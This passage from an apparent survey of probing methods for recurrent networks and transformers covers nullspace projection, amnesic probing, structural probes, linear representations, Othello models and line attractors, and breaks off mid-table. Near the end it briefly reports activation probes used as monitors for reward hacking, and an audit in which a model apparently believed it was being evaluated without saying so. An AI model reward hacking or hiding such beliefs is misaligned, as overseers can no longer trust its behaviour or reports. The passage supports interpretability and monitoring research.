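2. Remove the component of every activation vector $h$ that lies along $w$:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors, remove its direction as well, and continue until no linear classifier does better than always giving the most common answer.

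After the second step, $w \cdot h' = 0$ for every vector, so the first classifier now gives them all the same output. The vectors that satisfy this equation make up the nullspace of $w$. If the property has $k$ values, the classifier has $k$ weight vectors and each round can remove up to $k$ directions.

One round of projection is often not enough, because a classifier may not use everything that distinguishes the classes. Suppose singular states are centred on (2, 1) and plural states on (−2, −1), with much more noise in the first coordinate than in the second. The first classifier will rely almost entirely on the second coordinate. After that coordinate is removed, the averages still differ on the first, so the next classifier uses it, and the second round removes the only remaining dimension. Projecting out the direction between the two averages, (2, 1), would make them coincide in one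 round and keep one dimension.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this shortcut on word vectors. A single projection along the difference between averages hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method, and it changed the similarities between other words less.

### Amnesic probing of BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used iterative projection to test whether a network uses a property. They removed the property from BERT's final vectors, passed the result to the layer that predicts words, and measured how often that layer still predicted the right word. Removing any part of a vector might make predictions less accurate, so for comparison they removed the same number of random directions instead. They studied only BERT, a transformer, so their numbers are not evidence about recurrent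 networks.

Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly, because in this experiment it could see the word it had to predict. The table gives percentages except in the column for directions removed:

| Property | Most common label | Linear probe | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
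| Part of speech, fine | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probes for the start and end of a phrase beat guessing the most common label by about 25 points, yet removing this information did no harm. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions.

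The result for dependency labels, which give each word's grammatical relation to its parent in the parse tree, is much less clear. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so removing any 738 directions leaves almost nothing. In a second experiment, BERT had to guess a masked word from context, and its accuracy was 4.67% after removing either dependency information or random directions. Elazar and colleagues had said they would not treat such a match as evidence of use, but they still concluded from the first experiment that dependency information was important.

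They also reported almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the importance of the property (p = 0.87). This result depends on how one measures the probe's success. Named entities have the highest accuracy in the table, but always giving the same answer would score 86%. Ranking the six properties by how far the probe beats such a constant answer gives a correlation of 0.77 with the drop in word prediction. Six properties are too few to establish whether the correlation exists, and the phrase boundaries are a better argument against inferring use from accuracy. Even phrase boundaries may matter slightly when BERT has to guess the word, since removing them in that setting reduced performance by about one point more than removing random directions.

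The mistakes BERT made without part-of-speech information are the most convincing evidence that it uses that information. In the masked experiment, accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final".

Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from earlier layers. In the masked experiment, removing part of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although a probe could predict it accurately only towards the last layers. The layer where a probe works best may therefore not be the one where the information matters most, which is a problem for studies that compared LSTM layers by probe accuracy.

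### Collateral damage and surviving codes

If the output gets worse after a projection, the cause may be damage to something else. Suppose that a second property lies along a direction $v$. After the projection, its score becomes

$$v \cdot h' = v \cdot h - \frac{v \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,(w \cdot h)$$

so the score stays the same for every state only if $v$ and $w$ are at right angles. Random directions are a weak control for this. They show how much harm comes from losing that many dimensions, but a random direction is unlikely to overlap strongly with $v$.

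Elazar and colleagues therefore added a second control, in which they gave the network back the correct labels as extra inputs and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered to between 93% and 97% for every property except dependency labels, where it reached only 74%, so the projection for those labels had clearly removed other useful information. The recovery for the other properties suggests that their projections removed little else, but this is not conclusive, because retraining the output layer may also repair damage unrelated to the labels.

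A projection can also remove a property's linear encoding but leave a non-linear one. When Ravfogel and colleagues used projections to remove gender from word vectors, the accuracy of a linear classifier fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a classifier with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. If a network's output doesn't change after such a projection, the network may still be using the non-linear encoding.

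In an LSTM language model, the choice between "is" and "are" depends on a weighted sum of the last hidden state, so information that remains only in non-linear form could not affect that choice directly. It could do so at a later step, after passing through the gates.

*Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to remove non-linear codes as well by replacing the linear classifier with a neural network. If $f(h)$ is that network's log-odds for the property, the update is

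$$h' = h - \frac{f(h)}{\lVert \nabla f(h) \rVert^2}\, \nabla f(h)$$

For a linear classifier without a constant term, this update is the same as the nullspace projection. For a neural network classifier, the direction differs from one state to the next, so the method can follow a curved boundary. But one step no longer guarantees that the classifier fails, so the method repeats the update with new classifiers.

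Removed information can also return from elsewhere in the network. After Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words unmasked, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. In an LSTM, if an experimenter removes grammatical number from $h$ but not from the cell state $c$, the network can likewise write it back into $h$ at the next step.

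### Harding's criteria for representation

In 2018, Harding had worked with Giulianelli on the intervention that corrected an LSTM's hidden state. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, used ideas from the philosophy of cognitive science to set out what experiments like this would need to show. There are three criteria:

- *Information:* the activations carry information about the property.
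- *Use:* the network uses that information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation:* an activation can be wrong about the property of a particular input.

A probe that does well on held-out data meets only the first of the three criteria. Harding regards them as building blocks for a definition of representation rather than a complete definition, because philosophers disagree about the details.

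Testing for *Use* requires an intervention that removes the property and leaves everything else alone. To define this, Harding considers all the successful probes that could plausibly stand in for the way the rest of the network reads the activations. An intervention $a$ removes a property if it makes every such probe $g$ less certain, as measured by the entropy $H$ of its predictions:

$$H\big(g(a(h))\big) > H\big(g(h)\big)$$

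The predictions of the probes for every other property must stay almost the same. If the intervention then makes the network's output worse "in an expected way", the network was using the targeted property.

The last condition excludes irrelevant damage. In an example that Harding credits to a referee, a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% after "the man with the children". If removing the information about number makes the two equally likely, the model was using that information. If the model then gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its output may be worse, but it still favors a singular verb. By this standard, BERT's replacement of "and" with "rotate" is better evidence than the drop in accuracy alone.

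To test for *Misrepresentation*, the experimenter corrects the activation and checks whether the output improves. The 2018 intervention on the LSTM approximates this test, though it used only one probe for each vector it edited. The criterion helps explain errors. When a network prefers "is" after "the keys to the cabinet", its hidden state may encode the subject as singular, or it may correctly encode the subject as plural and something else may have determined the verb. Correcting the state should help in the first case but not necessarily in the second.

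Harding's account gives a different reason for preferring linear probes. The earlier debate was about how much a probe could learn by itself, whereas Harding wants the probe to resemble the part of the network that reads the activations. Each gate in an LSTM begins with a weighted sum of the previous hidden state, so a linear probe is a reasonable stand-in for one gate unit at the next step, but less suitable for what many gate units compute together. Harding also allows probes a more modest role, to find places where an intervention might be worthwhile. Lakretz and colleagues used their depth probe this way.

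No experiment can check every plausible probe or every other property, so Harding treats the evidence as a matter of degree. Iterative projection falls short because it considers only linear probes and removes more than it needs to. The definition requires only that the probe become less certain about the property, but the projection makes it completely uncertain. A smaller change would be less likely to disturb other properties. When two properties are so closely correlated that no intervention can separate them, Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which one the activations represent.

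### The decoder's dictum in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about brain scans. In a typical experiment, people look at two kinds of image in a scanner, and a linear classifier learns to tell from the pattern of brain activity which kind they saw. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, say that researchers often assume a successful classifier is strong evidence of what the activity represents. They call this assumption the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false. One of their examples of this assumption is King and Dehaene's 2014 review of temporal generalisation, the source of the matrices that Giulianelli and colleagues used on an LSTM.

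Their best counterexample comes from motion perception. Most cells in a visual area called MT+ respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in the primary visual cortex, V1. Yet one study they cite reported a decoding accuracy of 86% from V1 and only 65% from MT+. The classifier was probably exploiting a bias in how V1 responds to different directions, which has little to do with how the brain encodes motion.

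The strongest case for decoding rests on how neurons are thought to use their inputs. Processing cannot add information, so later visual areas can only put what the eye supplies into a more convenient form. If a neuron responds to a weighted sum of its inputs, a single neuron can extract in one step anything a linear classifier can decode. On this view, linear decoding is informative because it shows that the brain has put the information into a form it can use.

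Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" because they find whatever combination of signals separates the conditions, whether or not any neuron uses it. The information may also be encoded in a different form from the one the classifier's labels suggest. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation in which a decoder recovered the binary form of numbers from features of their decimal form. The decoder's success showed that the two number systems are systematically related, but not which one was in use.

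Part of this criticism does not apply to artificial networks. A brain scanner averages over many neurons, which can create or hide patterns, whereas researchers can record every unit of an LSTM exactly. They also know the weights applied to the state at later steps. Linear decoding is therefore easier to justify for an LSTM, but it still shows only that the network could use the information.

Decoding is also better evidence of use for some properties than for others. Tense is visible in the words, so a network may encode it even when the task doesn't require it, as in the experiments by Ravichander and colleagues. The value of a bracketed sum has to be computed, and Chrupała and Alishahi's linear model could predict it from a trained LSTM but not from an untrained one. Training is unlikely to make that difference unless the value, or something close to it, helps with the task.

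Ritchie and colleagues think decoding is more informative when it predicts behaviour in detail. In two studies they describe, people categorised images faster when their brain activity lay further from the classifier's boundary, as one would expect if the brain made a similar distinction. Bullinaria applied much the same test to the reading-aloud network in 1994, and the discriminant failed it.

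## 2019 to 2026: linear probing in transformers

Anything an LSTM will need later from the words it has already read must be in its current state, and its next step reads that state through weighted sums. Both facts make linear probes easier to justify. Transformers, the architecture of BERT, GPT-2 and almost all later large language models, also read their activations through weighted sums, but they can look at the activations for other words directly, so no single state has to hold everything.

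A transformer computes a vector for every token (a word or part of a word) at every layer. In its attention step, each token's vector takes in information from the others:

$$a_t = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts}\, V h_s$$

Here $h_s$ is the vector for token $s$, and $V$ is a learned matrix. The weights $\alpha_{ts}$ add up to one, and the network computes them from the vectors. The network adds $a_t$ to $h_t$ before the next layer. The sum covers the current and earlier tokens, as in GPT models, while BERT sums over the whole sentence.

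When an LSTM reads "the keys to the old cabinet", every state from "keys" onwards has to preserve the plural. A GPT model can keep the plural in the vector for "keys" and use attention to retrieve it at "cabinet", where it predicts the verb. A probe for number that fails at "old" is therefore much weaker evidence of lost information in a transformer than in an LSTM.

Researchers now fit probes by layer and token instead of by time step, which gives them many more places to look. A 197-token text in a 32-layer model produces 6,304 vectors. Reporting only the best of many probes inflates the result unless the researcher chooses the layer and token on separate data. Searching through principal components could have inflated Elman's results in the same way. The last layer isn't always the best one to probe. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes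 studies in which linear probes for sentiment did best in the middle layers and worse towards the end.

### Distances in the parse tree

In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) developed their hypotheses on LSTMs such as ELMo, then applied their probe without modification to BERT, a transformer.

Earlier probes had mostly predicted a label for each word. Hewitt and Manning asked whether the vectors for a sentence were arranged like its parse tree. In "the keys to the cabinet fell", "keys" depends on "fell", "to" on "keys" and "cabinet" on "to". "Fell" is therefore one edge away from its subject and three from "cabinet", although "cabinet" is the word right next to it. The structural probe looks for a matrix $B$ that makes squared distances between vectors match these counts. If $d_\ell(i,j)$ is the number of edges between words $i$ and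 $j$ in sentence $\ell$, which has $|s_\ell|$ words, the probe minimises

$$\sum_\ell \frac{1}{|s_\ell|^2} \sum_{i,j} \Big|\, d_\ell(i,j) - \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 \Big|$$

A second probe fits the squared length $\lVert B h_i \rVert^2$ to the word's depth, the number of edges between it and the root of the tree.

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than plain ones but left the reason open. Part of the reason is geometrical. If each edge in a tree is a unit step in its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and each word's position is the sum of the steps from the root to it, then two words differ by one step for each edge between them. By Pythagoras, their squared distance is exactly the number of those edges. Plain distances can't match the number of edges when a word has three dependents, because each pair of dependents would have to be 2 apart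 with the parent exactly halfway between them, and one point can't be the midpoint of all three pairs.

They scored the distance probe by joining the words of each test sentence into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance and counting the correct edges. The correlations below are between the predicted and true orderings.

| Vectors | Correct edges | Distance correlation | Root found | Depth correlation |
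|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: each word joined to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 | 2.9% | 0.27 |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% | 0.44 | 54.3% | 0.56 |
| Untrained LSTM on those word vectors | 59.8% | 0.73 | 64.4% | 0.75 |
| ELMo, first LSTM layer | 77.0% | 0.83 | 86.5% | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 0.87 | 90.1% | 0.89 |

The low score for word vectors without context shows that the probe cannot learn to parse from just any informative input. Training ELMo's recurrent layer added 17 points on edges compared with the untrained LSTM. It had a smaller effect on the distance correlation, because random recurrent weights already gave 0.73. Hewitt and Manning inspected the untrained network's trees and found mostly simple departures from a chain of neighbouring words.

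This is a stronger claim than earlier probes supported, because one matrix has to work for every sentence and get the distance between every pair of words roughly right, not only between a word and its parent. The shape also takes up a small part of the space. The vectors have up to 1,024 dimensions, but having $B$ project them onto more than 64 or 128 did not improve accuracy.

However, the shape appears only after a projection that the researchers fitted to parse trees, and a different projection might reveal a different shape. The probe can also separate some points that a linear probe cannot, because it squares the result of its linear transformation. For example, no linear probe can separate the four XOR points from earlier, but a depth probe with $B = (1\;\;1)$ separates them perfectly, because the squared length is 4 for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and 0 for the other two.

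Hewitt and Manning suggest that such distances could explain how a network gets agreement right despite attractors, since the verb is closer in the tree to its subject than to the attractors. They did not test whether changing the distances changes the choice of verb, so their results show that the distances can be decoded, but not that either model uses them.

### Three senses of "linear representation"

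Lee and colleagues credit a 2022 paper by Elhage and others with popularising the *linear representation hypothesis*, the claim that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. They counted two new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, pointed out that researchers had meant at least three things by it:

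- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read the concept from the activations.
- **Intervention:** adding a fixed vector to the activations changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.
- **Subspace:** pairs that differ only in the concept differ in the same direction, so that the vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man".

In the subspace sense of linear representation, pairs of words that differ in the same concept have vector differences that point in roughly the same direction. This sense also goes back to recurrent networks, since Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues reported such differences in 2013 in the word vectors of recurrent language models. A linear probe tests only the measurement sense, which is that a linear function can predict a concept's value from the network's activations.

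Park and colleagues worked out how the three are related at a model's last layer. If $\lambda$ is the final vector for the text so far and $\gamma(y)$ is the output vector for word $y$, the model gives $y$ a probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda \cdot \gamma(y))$. The common denominator cancels when two words are compared, so

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = \lambda \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big)$$

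The choice between any two words is therefore a linear function of the last vector, in LSTM language models as well as transformers. This follows from the output layer, whatever the network has learned. Training may or may not produce a single direction $\gamma_W$ that works for "queen" and "king", "woman" and "man", and all the other pairs. If it does, that direction also serves as a linear probe for the concept.

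The vector that changes a concept generally differs from the vector that detects it. Suppose the direction for male to female is $\gamma_W = (1, 0)$ and the direction for lower case to upper case is $\gamma_Z = (1, 1)$. Adding (1, 0) to $\lambda$ makes "queen" more likely relative to "king", but it also makes "King" more likely relative to "king". Adding (1, −1) has the same effect on gender without affecting capitalization, because its dot product with $\gamma_Z$ is zero. When Giulianelli and colleagues repaired an LSTM's state, they moved it along the probe's own weight vector, which is why their check on the model's other predictions mattered.

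Park and colleagues derived a formula for converting one kind of vector into the other. With $\Sigma$ as the covariance matrix of the output vectors of all the words in the vocabulary, they used

$$\lambda_W = \Sigma^{-1} \gamma_W$$

The derivation assumes that for a randomly chosen word, the values of concepts that can vary independently are uncorrelated. The experiments tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, such as verb endings and translations between languages. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the differences between matched words lined up with their average much better than differences between random words did. The direction from French to Spanish words also separated passages of French and Spanish Wikipedia, but the gender direction did not. After "Long live the", adding enough of the gender vector made "queen" the most likely next word and moved "king"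 out of the top five.

Park and colleagues also explain that if French texts were disproportionately about men, a probe fitted to detect language could learn to use gender, whereas a direction based on matched pairs would not.

Their theorems cover only the last layer, while most probing concerns earlier ones. The arithmetic experiments had the same limit, since the output layer helped determine the form of the answer. Critics have also questioned part of the geometrical evidence. Park and colleagues found that unrelated concepts lay almost at right angles under their measure, but *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that these near-right angles appear almost everywhere, even where they should not. Lee and colleagues note that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles anyway.

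The linear representation hypothesis has a strong version, that networks represent all the features they use as directions, and a weak version, that they represent some features this way. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples to the strong version, including a non-linear code in GRUs and days of the week arranged in a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. A straight line can separate any one of seven points on a circle from the other six, so linear probes for each day could all succeed without revealing the circle.

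The weak version has the opposite problem, since a single linear feature makes it true. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is "not one hypothesis but a family". Lee and colleagues argue that such a claim is testable only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data.

### An Othello board in two sets of labels

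Probing results can depend heavily on how the feature is defined, as a model trained on the board game Othello shows. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a variant of GPT to predict legal moves from sequences of past moves, with no information about the board or the rules. A move in Othello is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of past moves therefore doesn't directly show who owns which square, and the network has to work that out to predict legal moves reliably.

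Li and colleagues needed a non-linear probe to read the board from the activations, and they described the network's representation as non-linear. *Large language models learn to represent the world* explains how they tested whether the network used this representation. They adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probes decoded a slightly different position, then let the network continue. It predicted moves that were legal in the altered position.

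In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found a linear code by changing the labels. They reported that linear probes for "black" and "white" were only 62% to 75% accurate, but probes for "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was, reached 99% at the fourth layer.

The two sets of labels are related by XOR. For an occupied square, let $m$ be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $p$ be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

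$$c = m\,p$$

If the network stores $m$ and $p$ along separate directions, its states form the four-point pattern that no linear probe can sort by colour. A non-linear probe can recover the colour by multiplying $m$ and $p$ itself. Therefore, neither the non-linear probe's success nor the linear probe's failure showed that the network's own code was non-linear.

Fitting separate linear probes to Black's and White's turns would have revealed the pattern. Within either set of turns, $p$ is constant and a linear probe can read colour, but a probe fitted to Black's turns would be wrong about almost every disc on White's turns. The temporal generalisation matrix, which Giulianelli and colleagues used on an LSTM, would have shown alternating stripes of very high and very low accuracy.

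"Mine" and "yours" also suit the task better because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players, so the network can apply the same weights on every turn.

Nanda and colleagues could control the model's moves with simple vector arithmetic, so the code they found is linear in the intervention sense as well as the measurement sense. The earlier edits through non-linear probes had also worked, so a researcher whose intervention succeeds can conclude that the network uses information about the board, but could still be wrong about how the network encodes it.

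### Probes on unfamiliar tasks

A direction that predicts a property well on one dataset may not predict it well on another. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested this with their probes, which predict whether a state from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer in a run without that reasoning. They used two models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

They trained a separate probe for each of 25 tasks and tested it on questions it had not seen, keeping all the states from one chain of reasoning on the same side of the split. They then tested each probe on the other 24 tasks. The table gives the average AUC:

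| Test data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from the same task | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Another task of the same reasoning type | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| A task of a different reasoning type | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The probes beat chance on 587 of the 600 task pairs, so they had learned something more general than the details of a single task. But when the reasoning type changed, their margin over chance fell by more than half. For Llama, probes trained on arithmetic scored only 0.55 to 0.60 on the other types.

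Mehrafarin and Konstas also tried to control the answers. For each question, they took the average of the states that had produced the right answer, subtracted half the average of those that had not, and rotated the last state of the direct prompt toward the result. Without written reasoning, Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 85% and Qwen's from 52% to 86%. Using one averaged direction for a whole task did not improve accuracy, which was 46% for Llama and 50% for Qwen.

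In most tasks, a probe could read the property across questions from one direction, but one averaged direction could not be used to change it. On a task about judging causation, Qwen's probe scored only 0.52, but directions built for individual questions raised the model's accuracy to 86%. Building those directions required knowing which states had led to the right answer, so they may have partly encoded the answer itself. The results still show that success at reading a property does not guarantee success at changing it in the same model, or vice versa.

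They chose not to use the probes' weights as directions. A linear classifier's weights also cancel noise, so they may not point along the difference between the two classes. Suppose one unit carries the property plus noise and a second carries only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second unit from the first, so it gives weight to a unit that carries no information about the property.

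Some researchers now use probes as monitors. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking while the model is running. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the model's developers intended. A monitor can be useful even if the model never uses the direction that the probe measures, as long as the signal reliably accompanies the behaviour. Transfer matters more for a monitor, because it has to work in situations that its developers did not collect data on in advance.

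### Decoders that write text

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards this kind of work. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly for a full account of how networks work, but now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work within 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect their activations.

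*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into text. Its two models both start as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation vector into a written description, and the other reconstructs the vector from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains the pair to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original.

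Like PCA, the method needs no labels, so it can find things nobody thought to test for. Hupkes had acknowledged that diagnostic classifiers cannot do this. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model apparently believed it was being evaluated but did not mention it.

But the decoder is far more complex than a linear probe, which strengthens the old worry that a probe's output may reflect its own abilities rather than what the model represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions reveal traits such as a user's occupation when someone could infer them from the context. For example, if a user mentions a night shift and a ward full of patients, the description might identify the user as a nurse. The model under study may have inferred this, or its activation may only have preserved the words "ward" and "patients", from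 which the decoder inferred the occupation. The decoder began as a copy of the model, so it can make many of the same inferences.

Training to reconstruct the vector doesn't ensure that a description is faithful. The reconstructing model is another copy of the model, so it may produce much the same vector from "a nurse" as from "someone who works nights on a ward". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and they checked their case studies with other methods, including changing the prompt.

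Controls from earlier probing studies could help here too. Adi and colleagues removed the sentence vector to test how their classifier did without it. The equivalent would be to give a copy of the model the original text without the activation and see which of the same conclusions it reaches. Any conclusion it can reach from the text alone is weak evidence about what the activation contains.

A different approach derives the decoder from the network's own computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which reads concepts from a model's intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives that shows how small changes in one set of numbers affect another. The original lens averages Jacobians over many token positions. The new version groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group and learns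 how to combine them, mostly by discarding groups that give poor readings. The result is still a single linear map for each layer, so it is far less capable than a language model of making its own inferences.

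## 2019 to 2026: recurrent networks examined again

In work close to neuroscience, researchers had used Jacobians on recurrent networks for years before the Jacobian lens appeared. They also kept plotting hidden states along principal components. Elman had looked for structure in such plots, but these researchers computed the structure from the network's update equation and used the plots to display it.

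### States that barely move

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, searched for hidden states that a network's update leaves almost unchanged. Let $F(h)$ be the state that follows $h$ when no input arrives. For a network that updates in discrete steps, their measure of speed is

$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert F(h) - h \rVert^2$$

$q$ is zero at a fixed point, where the state doesn't move, and small at what they call a slow point. They started from states that the network visits in normal operation and adjusted each one until $q$ was close to zero. This search finds both stable and unstable fixed points, while letting the network run would find only the stable ones.

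Near a fixed point $h^*$, the update is approximately linear:

$$h_t - h^* \approx J\,(h_{t-1} - h^*)$$

$J$ is the Jacobian of the update. Each step multiplies a small displacement along one of its eigenvectors by the eigenvalue $\lambda$. The displacement dies out if $\lambda$ is smaller than 1 in absolute value, grows if it is larger, and persists if it is close to 1. A fixed point where every displacement dies out is an attractor in the dynamical-systems sense. At a saddle, displacements die out in some directions and grow in others.

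One of Sussillo and Barak's examples was a 1,000-unit network with three inputs, each of which occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1. Three outputs had to hold the sign of the latest pulse on the corresponding input, which requires eight memories. The search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each memory, and 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. Sussillo and Barak plotted the fixed points with the network's trajectories on the first three principal components. To test what one saddle did, they gradually increased the size of a pulse. The trajectories passed closer and closer to the saddle until the network switched to a different memory.

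This partly answers Kolen's objection that a researcher's choice of regions can create the automaton they report. Here the regions follow from the update equation, because each one contains the states that flow to the same attractor. But the network needs time to settle between inputs, and a network reading text receives a new word at every step.

### Sentiment as a position on a line

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the method to networks that read text. They trained LSTMs, GRUs, SRNs and a simpler gated network on three datasets to classify reviews as positive or negative, and describe an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews in most detail.

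Two or three principal components explained about 90% of the variance in this LSTM's hidden states. The states of an untrained LSTM were spread over many more dimensions. Elman did not make this comparison. In the plot, the state started near the centre and moved towards one end when the network read words like "amazing" and towards the other when it read words like "horrible".

The search found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a curve that ran in nearly the same direction as the output weights. At each of them, one eigenvalue was close to 1 and nearly all the others were clearly smaller. A word that pushes the state along the curve therefore has a lasting effect, while a push in most other directions soon fades. This arrangement is called a line attractor. For a word with input vector $x$, the lasting part of its effect $k$ steps later is approximately

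$$\lambda_1^k \; r_1 \, \big(\ell_1 \cdot J_{\text{inp}}\, x\big)$$

$J_{\text{inp}}\,x$ is the word's immediate effect on the state. The vector $\ell_1$ determines how much of that effect the network retains, and $r_1$ is the direction of the retained part. The number in brackets was positive for positive words, negative for negative words and near zero for neutral ones.

The eigenvalues also show how long a word affects the network's state. A displacement shrinks to about 37% of its size after $1/|\ln|\lambda||$ steps, which was about 1,000 words in the direction that decays most slowly and 100 in the next two. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so by the end, the first word would keep 84% of its effect in the slowest direction but only 17% in the next two.

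A linear probe would easily decode sentiment from these states, since the network's output layer is a linear classifier for sentiment. But the probe's score would not show how the network builds up its estimate or how long each word affects it. A probe also has only one weight vector, whereas this analysis separates the direction that determines what the network stores from the direction along which the network stores it.

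According to Maheswaranathan and colleagues, the networks were mostly counting positive and negative words. The accuracies fit that explanation. A classifier that ignores word order got 93.4% of Yelp reviews right, compared with 95.1% for the LSTM, and on IMDB film reviews it did better than all four kinds of network.

The linear approximation was off by about 10% at each step, and the errors accumulated. When run over whole reviews, it classified them much less accurately than the LSTM did. It also did not explain phrases like "not bad". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studied such phrases with a GRU on an artificial task, in which "not" affected the next four words and "extremely" only the next one. The GRU again had a line of nearly stable states, and the modifiers' effects corresponded to other directions, along which changes to the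 state decay quickly.

PCA worked well here because the task requires the network to track essentially one number, far fewer than a language model must track. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) explains that with $N$ classes, the stable states occupy $N - 1$ dimensions, so two classes give a line and three a triangle.

### A memory that linear probes miss

A linear probe is well suited to reading a sum of positive and negative words. But in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) found networks that remembered sequences almost perfectly, even though a linear probe could hardly read what they had stored.

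Their GRUs read one to nine random symbols from a set of 30, followed by a marker, then had to output the same symbols in order. Each output symbol became the network's next input. The researchers trained networks with 48 to 1,024 units on a million sequences, and even the smallest reproduced 95% of the test sequences without error.

They first guessed that each position had its own subspace, a set of directions reserved for the symbol there. To test this, they learned a rotation of the final hidden state and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. They then copied the dimensions for one or more positions from one sequence's state into another's. If the guess was right, the network would output the second sequence with only the symbols at those positions replaced. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols. Neither version worked on the networks with 48 or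 64 units.

The researchers then plotted the gates. In the 1,024-unit network, the gates closed sharply, at different positions for different units. In the 64-unit network, they closed gradually and together, so each new symbol entered the state at a smaller scale than the last. The researchers called this an onion representation because a symbol's position corresponds to the size of its contribution, and the network has to peel off the largest contribution to reach the next.

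A small example shows why this defeats a linear probe. Let the symbol A be the vector (1, 0) and B the vector (0, 1), and let the second symbol enter at 0.4 times its full size:

| Sequence | State |
|---|---|
| AA | (1.4, 0) |
| AB | (1, 0.4) |
| BA | (0.4, 1) |
| BB | (0, 1.4) |

The larger coordinate identifies the first symbol. Subtracting that symbol's full-size vector leaves a remainder that identifies the second. For AB, (1, 0.4) minus (1, 0) is (0, 0.4), so the second symbol is B. A linear probe can't do this because the vector to subtract depends on the first symbol. The four states lie on a straight line in the order of the table, so the second symbol alternates between A and B along the line. As in the XOR example, no single threshold can classify more than three of them correctly.

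The GRU does the subtraction over several steps. After it outputs the first symbol, it receives that symbol as input and subtracts it from the state, which leaves the second symbol as the largest. The output layer can then read each symbol linearly at the step where the GRU outputs it.

The researchers tested this explanation by editing the final state. They learned one vector $e$ for each symbol and a set of scaling factors $s_j$ for each position $j$, and replaced symbol $a$ with symbol $b$ by setting

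$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_b - e_a)$$

They also built an onion probe, which identifies a symbol, subtracts its scaled vector and repeats. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

| | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own output | 95 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
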